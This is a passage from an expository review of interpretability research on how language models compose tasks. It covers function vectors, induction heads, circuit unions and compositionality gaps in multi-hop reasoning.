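Naming a capital is a very short task, but *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar vectors in long written solutions. The solutions were mostly to the travelling salesperson problem, which means finding the shortest route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The models were Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version with extra training in reasoning.

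Lippl and colleagues recorded the hidden state in layer 17 at every token of the models' solutions. They used a standard clustering algorithm to sort these states into 50 groups, rather than choosing the steps in advance, and then read the text around each group's tokens. One group appeared where the model chose the nearest city, and others where it proposed a new route, added up distances or checked its work. Labels generated automatically by a language model mostly matched the researchers' own.

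To turn a group into a vector, they averaged the outputs of 35 heads over the group's tokens. They had selected these heads using Todd and colleagues' method on six simple word tasks, such as giving opposites and plurals. They then added each vector to Phi-4's hidden state while it worked on the problem:

| Vector | Measure | Best setting | Layer 17, strength 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the nearest-city rule | +56.1% | +0.7% |
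| Generate a path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% | +58.4% |
| Compute distance | Tokens before the first sum of distances | −86.5% | −85.9% |
| Final answer | Tokens before the final answer | −81.5% | −60.5% |
| Compare or verify 1 | Number of comparison words | +1,103.7% | +30.5% |
| Compare or verify 2 | Number of verification words | +706.5% | −26.1% |

The results at the best settings overstate how well the vectors work in general, because Lippl and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the largest effect for each entry. At one fixed setting, three vectors still had large effects, but the nearest-neighbour vector did almost nothing and the second verification vector reduced the number of verification words. Lippl and colleagues say the nearest-neighbour vector works better in slightly earlier layers.

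A vector could also raise these counts just by making certain words more likely. To test this, the researchers built substitute vectors that promote the same top 100 tokens. The substitute for the nearest-neighbour vector raised the share of such routes by only 21.1%, so the original does more than promote words. But the substitute for the first verification vector increased comparison words by 2,458.5%, more than twice as much as the original. The rise in comparison words is therefore weak evidence that the model was comparing more.

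The steps are not independent. When Lippl and colleagues used the setting that worked best for each vector's own step, the vectors for distances, final answers and verification all eliminated nearest-neighbour routes and cut the number of different routes by at least 95%. Adding a vector throughout a solution probably keeps the model on one step when it should move to the next. An explanation of the whole solution would also have to cover what makes the model change steps, which the vectors alone don't explain.

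#### Moving steps between tasks

Some of the steps also work on other tasks. Lippl and colleagues extracted vectors for "give the first node" and "give the last node" from short puzzles about paths. They added these to Phi-4's state just after it wrote a route while solving a travelling salesperson problem. The "first" vector made Phi-4 mention the first city more often, and the "last" vector did the same for the last city. Neither vector significantly affected mentions of the other city. These specific effects in a very different setting are strong evidence that the vectors keep their roles.

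In their other transfer experiment, they took four vectors from solutions to problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, and added them to travelling salesperson solutions. All four significantly increased the number of routes and the share that followed the nearest-city rule. This result is harder to interpret because one of the four was a vector for solving equations, which has no obvious connection with choosing cities. The vectors may simply have pushed Phi-4 towards a more thorough style of reasoning.

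#### A sum that works in some models

Lippl and colleagues also tested addition on a task that combines two skills, recognising the end of a path and comparing rewards. One prompt gives the path B-O-Q-D-A with rewards of 65 for A and 75 for Y, and the path C-W-V with rewards of 15 for V and 45 for Y. The right answer is A, which has the highest reward of any node that ends a path. (Y has more but isn't on either path.)

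Llama-3-8B can do this with examples but not without them. Without examples, adding either skill's vector helped, and adding both brought the model close to its performance with examples. The researchers repeated the test on Phi-4, Phi-4-Reasoning and three Qwen models, and found that adding both vectors worked in some models but not others. They suggest that models may combine skills in different ways.

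Even the success in Llama-3-8B may not require one step to use the result of another. Suppose the first vector adds 2 to the logits of A and V because they end paths, while the second adds 3 to Y and 2 to A because of their rewards. A then has the highest total with 4, ahead of Y with 3 and V with 2. Two independent additions to the logits would be enough to find the answer. A better test would use a task in which the second step can't begin until the first has finished.

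### Tasks without a single vector

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a simple kind of task that often defeats a single vector. They combined a task with its reverse, so that the model must turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". They used Hendel and colleagues' kind of task vector, in Llama-7B:

| Task | Vector, forwards | Vector, backwards | Vector, both ways | Ten examples, both ways |
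|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Present and past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Opposites | – | – | 73% | 83% |

The letters are the clearest case because the model did the two-way task perfectly from examples. With the vector, it usually found the right letter but chose between small and capital almost at random.

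Dong and colleagues explain this with a theory of simplified transformers, in which a task vector acts like a single worked example. Given one example with input p and output q, such a model can only estimate the task as a rank-one matrix, W = qpᵀ. This matrix turns any input x into q multiplied by the number p · x. If W turns x into y and y back into x, both must be multiples of q, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1. The only possible two-way tasks are therefore copying (y = x) and negation (y = −x). This fits the experiment, in which the vector scored 98% on copying and did fairly well on opposites.

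Taken literally, however, the argument also rules out tasks that a single vector can do. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so it couldn't turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, yet the real vector did this 91% of the time. The rest of the network must contribute something that the simplified theory omits. The experiments showing that a vector fails on two-way tasks are more convincing than this explanation of why it fails. A simpler possibility is that a two-way task needs a decision that depends on the input, and a fixed vector may not be enough to make the model decide. Supplying more vectors helped a little. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on two-way tasks, 70.4% with one task vector added, and 72.5% with a different vector at every example.

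#### One task, several formats

A task can also need different vectors when the question format changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven tasks from English word pairs, word pairs in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same task, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts.

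The test prompts gave examples of opposites, then examples of French translation, and then the word "salty". Without an added function vector, Llama 3.1 70B tends to translate the word. Adding a vector for opposites extracted from English word pairs raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector extracted from French pairs made the beginnings of French words for "sweet" more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Each vector encoded both the task and the format of the prompts it came from.

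Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs are similar for prompts with the same task, whatever the format. They called the sums of these heads' outputs concept vectors. For "salty", the concept vectors taken from the three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points. But concept vectors generally had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and they had very little effect on prompts without examples. The two kinds of head barely overlapped. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 of each kind had only one head in common.

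Smaller format changes are less of a problem. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts, with labels such as "input" and "output", and GPT-J's function vectors still gave an average accuracy of 40.0% on prompts without examples. A catalogue could therefore have one entry for "opposite", as the multilingual features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest. However, the activations that make a model give an opposite may still depend on the format.

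Even within one format, a vector may not represent the task alone. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vectors in models trained from scratch were often weak and mixed with information about the particular question. Getting strong, separate task vectors required adding a term to the training objective, so training doesn't automatically produce a clean code for each task.

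### Function-vector heads and induction heads

The heads that supply function vectors mostly attend to the answers in the examples, which looks like induction (continuing a repeated pattern). Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten such heads in GPT-J also behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens, but the other seven don't.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each measure. In seven models the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the measures are related, since in most models the function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90–95% of all heads.

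This relationship can make ablation misleading. Much of the importance that researchers had attributed to induction heads in learning tasks from examples came from heads that do both jobs. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on these tasks, but when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, the damage in models with more than a billion parameters was no worse than from removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused substantial damage. In most of the models, though, removing induction heads did more than removing function-vector heads to reduce how much the model's predictions improve later in a long text.

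Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that end up supplying function vectors begin with high induction scores, which then fall. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They suspect that learning induction first helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads still develop if induction heads can't. They also consider that these heads may keep doing induction alongside other work, though this fits less well with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

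### Triggering a task and explaining it

Even a perfect function vector might not explain how the model does the task. In the MOS 6502 microprocessor, a particular byte in a program makes the chip add. Someone could learn the byte for every instruction without knowing how the adder works. Similarly, 1,000 function vectors would let us make a model do 1,000 tasks without explaining how it does any of them.

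Todd and colleagues agree that a function vector triggers a task rather than performing it, and they have strong evidence. The same vector works for every country, but what it promotes depends on the country. With "South Africa", it mostly promoted the beginnings of South African city names, such as Pretoria and Johannesburg, and had much less effect on London or Paris. The knowledge of which cities are in South Africa must therefore come from the rest of the model. The vector also has almost no effect when added in late layers, so it must depend on processing in the layers that follow. It can't simply shift each word towards its answer either. If adding a vector v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot", then adding v twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero.

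The reuse of heads doesn't answer the objection either. In GPT-J, the same ten heads supply the vectors for dozens of tasks, so they easily meet the first condition, that the parts recur. But these heads pass on which task the examples demonstrate, so two tasks can share all ten and still produce their answers through entirely different mechanisms.

The best reply is that selecting a task is part of doing it, and accounts of how models add don't yet fully explain how a model selects addition. Research on function vectors partly fills this gap by identifying which attention heads transmit the choice of task and what they send.

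The algebra also provides some evidence about how the model carries out the task. When first-capital plus last-copy minus first-copy makes a model name the last country's capital, later layers must be responding fairly separately to "last" and to "capital". By contrast, if we added the bytes for two of the 6502's instructions, we would have no reason to expect a byte that does both. Todd and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may select the item while another transforms it, though this describes the parts of the task only coarsely.

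Function vectors also make it easier to look for parts that tasks share. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without a vector, then ablate later components to see which ones the vector's effect depends on. If the same components were necessary for first-capital and last-capital, but not for either copying task, they would be good candidates for a reusable part that looks up capitals. This argument is much weaker for translation, where the vectors usually fail even though the model can do the task from examples.

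## Whether a composite task's circuit is the sum of its parts' circuits

Adding function vectors combines the signals that select tasks, but researchers can also try to combine the circuits that carry out the tasks. If a model computes "(61 − 45) × 45" with the same parts it uses for subtraction and for multiplication, the circuits for those two tasks should together contain most of the circuit for the whole problem.

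### Three things called composition

Researchers call at least three kinds of network a composition of two parts:

1. The network can do either of two tasks, depending on the prompt.
2. It does one task and then uses the result in the other, as in the calculation above.
3. It satisfies two demands at once. For example, it picks out images in which one shape is inside another and also touches it.

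Only sequences and joint demands test whether known parts explain a composite task. A model with completely separate machinery for every task could still do either of two tasks, and joining their circuits might even be especially easy because they would have less in common to disturb. A sequence also needs machinery that passes the first result to the second part in a usable form, and a joint demand needs machinery that combines two answers into one. We can ask how much of this connecting machinery there is and whether different tasks share it.

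Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the "either task" kind in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*. They found circuits in GPT-2 Small for six types of grammatical agreement, such as choosing "this sketch" over "this sketches". They then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every weight and connection that belonged to either one and setting the rest to zero. The joined circuits scored between 80% and 100% on each task, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that two circuits can coexist, but not that GPT-2 Small uses either of them in a larger task.

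A network that can do either of two tasks needs some routing to choose between them, and circuits found separately for each task can leave that routing out. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained small networks to add or multiply two numbers according to an instruction, and searched for the weights that each operation needs. When they kept only the weights for one operation, a simple feedforward network tended to perform that operation whatever the instruction was. A search that uses only addition problems doesn't need to keep the weights that distinguish "add" from "multiply", so joining the two circuits may not restore them.

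### Joining circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to follow ten instructions for editing strings of symbols. Six of them apply to a single string:

| Instruction | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
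| Shift | B C D A |

They represented each circuit as a mask that assigns a 1 or a 0 to each unit, meaning each individual output of the attention and MLP blocks. Units assigned a 0 are fixed at their average over that task's prompts, and the rest work normally. They searched for each mask by rewarding a match with the full model's output and penalising the number of units kept. The union of two masks keeps every unit that either mask keeps.

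Most pairs of circuits have a Jaccard overlap between 0.20 and 0.30, whereas two random circuits the size of those for copy and repeat would overlap by about 0.09. The copy circuit is the smallest, and the other circuits contain most of it. The echo, repeat and swap circuits can also copy strings fairly well, so copying looks like a shared primitive. But the copy circuit can't do the repeat task, even though copying the string twice would be enough, so the repeat circuit must contain something more. This may be whatever makes the model start again at the end of the string.

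Overlapping circuits aren't necessarily interchangeable. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlap by 0.36 to 0.42, more than most, but they perform each other's tasks worse than many pairs that overlap less.

Mondorf and colleagues then tested the unions:

| Task | Circuits | Accuracy separately | Accuracy of union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Repeat, reverse | 6%, 0% | 78% |
| Shift | Swap, reverse | 7%, 0% | 33% |
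| Copy | Repeat, reverse | 90%, 0% | 80% |
| Reverse | Swap, reverse | 27%, 96% | 45% |

They interpret the new abilities as a sign of some modularity. The echo result is striking, but repeating and reversing a string, in either order, doesn't produce an echo. The union may be better at echoing simply because it contains more of the full model, which echoes almost perfectly. To test this, researchers could add the same number of other units to the repeat circuit and see whether it can also echo.

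The reversing result counts more clearly against the idea that circuits add up. The reverse circuit scores 96%, but the union, which contains every unit in that circuit, scores 45%. The full model contains every unit in the union and scores 98.9%, so adding units first lowers accuracy and then raises it.

The extra units from the swap circuit could be harmful in two ways. They might always push the output towards the swapped string, while other units in the full model counteract them. The effects could then still be additive, with the union missing some of the terms. Alternatively, the full model might switch the extra units off when the instruction is to reverse, which would be an interaction. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, but in either case the two circuits leave out something the full model needs to keep them from interfering.

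The 27% is also weaker evidence of a shared ability than it seems. Swapping and reversing give the same result for strings of two or three symbols. The test prompts also include repeated uses of an instruction, and swapping twice and reversing twice both restore the original string. The swap circuit could get all these answers right without being able to reverse longer strings.

The model's original training included instructions that chain different operations, such as reversing a string and then shifting it, but Mondorf and colleagues tested the unions only on prompts that use one type of operation. Their experiments can therefore help show whether circuits interfere with each other, but not whether the model performs a two-step edit by combining the circuits for its steps.

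### One calculation after another

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, come closer to testing a sequence. Their combined task consists of problems like "(61 − 45) × 45". They found one circuit for addition and subtraction, another for multiplication and division, and a third for the combined task. They then merged the first two and counted how many of the highest-scoring connections in this union were also among the highest-scoring in the combined circuit:

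| Circuits compared | Shared in top 100 | Shared in top 500 | Shared in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and combined task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

The controls matter because circuits can overlap heavily without being specific to their tasks. Here, the two subtasks' circuits already share 51 of their top 100 connections, only 18 fewer than the 69 that the union shares with the combined circuit. Among the top 1,000, the union matches fewer than half of the combined circuit's connections.

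An even more useful control would compare each subtask's circuit with the combined circuit. If multiplication and division alone shared 65 of the top 100 connections with the combined task, adding the other circuit would explain very little. The published controls can't rule this out, because neither involves the combined task.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also used the circuits to guide fine-tuning. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model, and gave larger matrices to the five layers whose connections seemed most important. The model initially solved 0.9% of the combined problems. After fine-tuning, it solved 67.2% when they chose the layers using the combined circuit, 65.5% when they used the union, and 62.3% when they chose at random. Ordinary LoRA reached 64.7% with more than twice as many trainable parameters.

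Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the union "can effectively represent" the circuit for the combined task. The fine-tuning results support the narrower conclusion that the union helps identify useful layers. They didn't run the union by itself on the combined problems, so we don't know whether it could solve any of them.

The union of the subtasks' circuits is likely to miss some connections that the composite task needs. When the model calculates "16 × 45", it can read both numbers from the prompt. In "(61 − 45) × 45", the 16 never appears, so the model has to get it from the subtraction. Neither subtask on its own needs a connection that carries the result of the subtraction to the multiplication. Some of the connections missing from the union may do this, while others may only deal with the brackets.

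#### Learning the same operation twice

A model might not even use the same circuit for multiplication in a two-step problem as it does for simple multiplication. Csordás and colleagues found that networks learned addition twice when trained to calculate a + b and c + d with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. After they removed all the weights needed for the first sum, a feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps) did so almost every time.

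Csordás and colleagues suggest that learning to route both pairs of numbers to one adder was harder for the networks than learning addition a second time. These networks had no attention heads to help with the routing. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition neurons for months and ordinary sums, so a large language model can sometimes learn to share neurons between tasks, but we can't assume that it does so for every operation.

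They found a related problem in networks that did include a transformer. The task was to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained the networks on all kinds of command, then kept only the weights needed for a smaller set in which "jump" always appeared alone. Other verbs still appeared in combinations, so a general rule for "twice" should have survived. But the reduced networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", which suggests that the full networks had relied on weights specific to those combinations. Some of the removed weights may instead have helped to represent "jump" itself, if the networks need fewer such weights when the word appears alone.

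### Two demands at once

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, started with a composite task and looked for its parts. They trained image networks on sets of four pictures. In each set, three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth. It could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or match each picture to a template that represents only the combination.

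To find out which, they searched the trained network for a subnetwork that detects "inside", and tested it in two ways:

- Run the subnetwork alone. It should find exceptions that fail the "inside" condition, but not those that fail only the "touching" condition.
- Remove it from the full network. The opposite should happen.

A network that stored only the combination should fail both tests. Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with other visual rules and with sentences, where the rule might require both a singular subject and a singular verb. Most of the results suggested that the networks had separate subnetworks for the parts of a rule. But one network that had to check both number and contact had a small separate subnetwork for contact and none for number.

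A search for subnetworks can sometimes create the ability it is looking for, so the researchers also searched randomly initialised networks. Three of the results for image networks did not differ from these controls, but the others did. This is good evidence that some networks break a combined task into parts. It doesn't explain how the networks combine the two answers, and the researchers had to decide in advance which parts to look for.

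#### Building a syllable classifier

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) worked in the other direction, starting with 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detects whether a recording contains a particular English vowel or consonant. They combined these circuits into a system that identifies syllables with one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

Simply taking the union of the masks worked badly, even for pairs of vowels. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights in a layer while others kept 15–20%, so the larger circuit dominated. Weights that helped one circuit could also harm another. Wei and colleagues had to add several things:

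1. They rescaled each circuit according to its size. For example, if two circuits keep 2% and 18% of a weight matrix, the geometric mean is 6%, so they multiply the first circuit's weights by 3 and divide the second's by 3.
2. They merged the circuits one matrix at a time, and only where this barely reduced each circuit's accuracy. Elsewhere, circuits kept private masks.
3. They tuned a threshold for each sound, which determines how confident its detector must be.
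4. They found another circuit to detect whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and wrote a template that puts the two sounds in that order.

The finished system identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, far above chance given the 720 possible combinations of 15 vowels, 24 consonants and two orders. A version that used the same pipeline but kept all the circuits separate scored 66.0%. At least some circuits shared a mask for 99.5% of the matrices, but all of them shared one for only 30.3%.

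This is strong evidence that circuits can share many of their components with little loss, but much weaker evidence that HuBERT recognises syllables by combining these circuits. The unmerged version could already identify syllables because the researchers had supplied the template and the steps for using it. They didn't compare their system with a circuit that HuBERT itself uses for whole syllables.

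### Are masks too crude a test?

A defender of the catalogue could object that a union fails because the circuits were joined badly, though the model may combine the same mechanisms well. *CircuitTree* supports this objection. The repairs changed neither the circuits nor the model, so the simple union performed poorly largely because of how Wei and colleagues had joined the circuits.

There is also a specific problem with the string-editing unions. When Mondorf and colleagues join two circuits, they fix the excluded units at their averages for the first circuit's task. These averages can carry information about which instruction the model received, so the union may get a constant hint to perform the first task. Their additional results are consistent with this:

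| Union | First task, own circuit | First task, union | Second task, own circuit | Second task, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, then repeat | 94% | 84% | 86% | 0% |
| Reverse, then echo | 96% | 80% | 93% | 6% |
| Shift, then echo | 95% | 56% | 93% | 46% |

Performance always drops more on the second task, and in two cases the union can barely do it. The drop from 96% to 45% on reversing may have the same cause, since swap was probably the first circuit in that union. Running every union in both orders would show how much of the drop comes from the averages. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting excluded units to zero, and their unions work better, although their tasks are easier and more alike.

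*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that, by penalising overlap between circuits, it found several different ones for the same task that were each small, complete and faithful to the model. A union of two tasks' circuits therefore uses only one of several possible circuits for each task, and a different pair might work better. Searching for a small circuit also tends to leave out backup components that might protect the full model from disruption by the other task's units.

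Bayat Makou and colleagues also point to evidence that different templates for the names task produce different circuits. A circuit for "61 − 45" might therefore differ from the circuit for the same subtraction inside brackets partly because the wording has changed.

Because of these problems, the failure of the union of the parts' circuits on a composite task is weak evidence against explaining tasks from known parts. The problems also weaken the case for such explanations, because a list of parts that works only after rescaling, private masks and a hand-written template doesn't yet explain the whole task. Some of these repairs may compensate for damage done by the masks, while others may substitute for routing that the model itself performs.

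A better experiment would run the union of the subtraction and multiplication circuits on "(61 − 45) × 45", while replacing everything outside it with activations from a similar problem with different numbers, so that the model still has the general information that this is a two-step calculation. If the union failed, researchers could add connections from the composite task's circuit until it worked, then test the same connections on other pairs of operations. If these connections also carried the result of an addition into a division, they would be good candidates for a general rule. They would be task-specific if every pair needed different ones.

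## Failures to combine known steps, and what they reveal

A model may know who directed a film and when that director was born, but still fail when asked for the birth year of the film's director. Press and colleagues documented failures like this in GPT-3 models in 2022, in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. The compositionality gap is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those for which it can do every step separately:

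gap = 1 − (questions with every step and the combination right) / (questions with every step right)

The model's answers alone are not enough to show whether known parts explain a task. This applies both to a large gap, which seems to count against such an explanation because the model has the parts and still can't do the task, and to a small gap, which seems to count in favour.

### Calculating the gap

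*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 chains such as Mona Lisa → Leonardo → Italy. It asked about each step separately, and then asked the combined question in different wordings:

| Model | Step 1 right | Step 2 right | Combined, first wording | Combined, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
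| Gemma-3-1B | 20 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

With the first wording, the gap is 8/20 (40%) for Qwen and 9/20 (45%) for Gemma. Llama can do both steps for only 19 of the 20 chains. If it also failed the combined question for the remaining chain, its gap is 7/19 (37%), but if it got that question right another way, the gap is 8/19 (42%). The totals don't show which happened, so we need the results for each chain.

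The gap also depends on the wording. Qwen's falls to 30% with the second wording. Gemma's stays at 45%, but it answered some chains correctly in only one of the two wordings. It got nine right in both and 13 in at least one, so its gap is 35% if a correct answer in either wording counts.

The models often gave the intermediate result as their answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases they seem to have stopped after the first step.

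### Eighteen two-step tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested a wider range of combinations. Each of their 18 tasks applies one function to an input x and a second function to the result, so the answer is g(f(x)). For example:

| Task | x | f(x) | g(f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, then Spanish | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Film's director, then birth year | Cape Fear | Martin Scorsese | 1942 |
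| Landmark's country, then capital | Taq-i Kisra | Iraq | Baghdad |
| Add 100, then double | 922 | 1022 | 2044 |

The prompts contained ten examples of inputs and answers but no description of the task. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Across tasks, the share of examples on which the model could do all the steps did not correlate with the share on which it could also do the combination (r² = 0.00).

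Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each. These are their 2025 results:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gains diminished, and the gap didn't shrink at all between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Writing down an intermediate result puts it back into the input, so the second step becomes much like a separate question. The reasoning models' smaller gaps are what we would expect if models can do each step but have trouble connecting the steps internally. However, the paired models also differ in their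 training, so writing out intermediate results may not account for the whole improvement.

Some of the failures may come from not recognising the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to eliminating it.

### Intermediate results inside the model

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to see how models get the right answer. This method applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. They scored each word as 1 divided by its rank, so a word ranked fourth scores 0.25.

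When Llama 3 3B found the Spanish opposite of an English word, the English opposite became prominent before the Spanish answer did. This is compositional computation, in which the model works out f(x) on the way to g(f(x)). When the model found the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never became prominent. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this direct computation, meaning they could not detect an intermediate result.

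Similar tasks can differ in whether the model shows a clear signal for an intermediate result. Two arithmetic tasks differed only in whether the model had to add 10 or 100 before doubling, but the signal for the intermediate number was clear in only one of them. In 82% of individual examples, the highest score for an intermediate result was either clearly high (at least 0.5) or clearly low (below 0.1).

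A word can be visible in the residual stream without affecting the answer, so they also patched activations between tasks with the same first step. For example, to find the German opposite of "philosophical", the model can first find "practical" and then translate it to "praktisch". Copying the state containing "practical" into a run on the Spanish opposite of "bogus" should then make "práctico" more likely. Across many such pairs, the original answer became less likely and the Spanish word for the new opposite became more likely, which is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate result. But the German answer also became more likely by a similar amount, so the copied state carried something besides the English opposite. The effects were smaller for questions about products and the companies that make them.

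The evidence for direct computation is weaker because the logit lens detects only information that resembles an output word, and Llama could represent Scorsese in another form. A model can also use both routes at once, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did on the Dallas prompt.

### Predicting which route a model takes

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that a model skips the intermediate result when the whole task corresponds to a simple shift between its input and output vectors. For each task, they looked for a single vector v such that

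u(y) ≈ e(x) + v

where e(x) is the average starting vector of the input's tokens, and u(y) is the direction that the final matrix uses to score the first token of the answer. They estimated v from 100 examples and checked how well it predicted the rest.

The signal for an intermediate result was weaker on tasks that the shift fitted better. In Llama 3 3B, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in that signal across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse (r² = 0.65). The average r² over five models was 0.66.

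A single shift fits opposites badly, in Spanish as in English, because it can't turn both "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". A shift might fit birth years well simply because all the answers are years, whose vectors are probably close together. One shift could land near all of them without distinguishing Scorsese's birth year from anyone else's, and the rest of the network would still have to find the right year. A good fit can therefore help predict which route a model takes without explaining how it gets the answer.

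The correlation also depends on how researchers decode the intermediate result. With another decoding method, which runs the hidden state through more of the model, r² fell to 0.30.

Accuracy was only weakly correlated with the route the model took. The r² between accuracy and the strength of the intermediate signal was 0.22, though it was higher in OLMo 2 13B, at 0.45. The r² between accuracy and the fit of the shift was 0.10. Either route can succeed or fail. For example, a model can associate a film with a year without representing the director, or find the right opposite and then mistranslate it. Khandelwal and Pavlick found clear intermediate signals on many questions that the model got wrong.

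These failures suggest that a model's primitives are whatever its training has taught it to represent well, and that it combines steps only for other tasks. If so, going from a film to its director's birth year could be a single primitive for the model, although people see two steps. This would make a catalogue of primitives much longer. With 50 relations there are up to 2,500 ordered pairs, and researchers would have to find out which pairs the model treats as one step.

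### Facts that a model knows but cannot combine

Researchers can rule out memorised combinations by teaching a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. These successes are strong evidence of composition because the models can't have seen the combinations before.

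The failures seem to come partly from how the models learned the facts. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step needs to read it as an entity. When the researchers stored facts in the form the second step needs, the model combined them more often than facts it already knew.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also locates the problem in the second step. Models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled ones they had practised during training, but failed when it didn't, even if they knew both facts.

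One possible explanation is that the result of the first step arrives too late for the second step to use. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which lower layers find the intermediate result and upper layers use it to find the answer. Suppose a model identifies a film's director in layer 20 but looks up birth years in layers 10 to 15. It can give Scorsese's birth year when the question names him, but not when the question names only his film, because it identifies him after the layers that look up birth years. GPT-2 Medium may have a similar problem on the colour task, where information about the object seems to arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use.

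Biran and colleagues found evidence of such delays in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They corrected some failures by copying a state from a later layer back to an earlier one. This adds no facts and changes no weights, so the model must already have contained what was needed to answer correctly. But timing may not explain every case. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models always perform the steps in layer order.

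*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* also describes a remedy that trains a model to map each intermediate entity to itself. This makes the entity's form as the output of one step more like its form as the input to the next. In a simplified setting, models trained this way could answer two-step questions without having trained on any. This suggests that they had lacked a general connection between steps, rather than separate machinery for every pair of facts.

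### Combining skills shown in the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found failures of a different kind. They invented symbols for simple operations and demonstrated them in the prompt:

| What the example shows | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with their opposites | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
| Swap the words | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
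| Both | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |

The model then had to apply both operations to a new input, such as "* Rich Humble #", for which the answer is "Proud Poor". Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on nine combinations like this, varying the number of examples of each kind.

More examples of the combination helped, as we would expect, but more examples of the separate operations generally made the models worse at combining them. For instance, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each separate operation rose from 2 to 30.

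The wrong answers help explain this. Models often did only one of the two operations, and the more examples they had of the first operation, the more often they did only that one. They seemed to match the new input to whichever examples had similar symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the question with different ones, adding simple examples had little effect.

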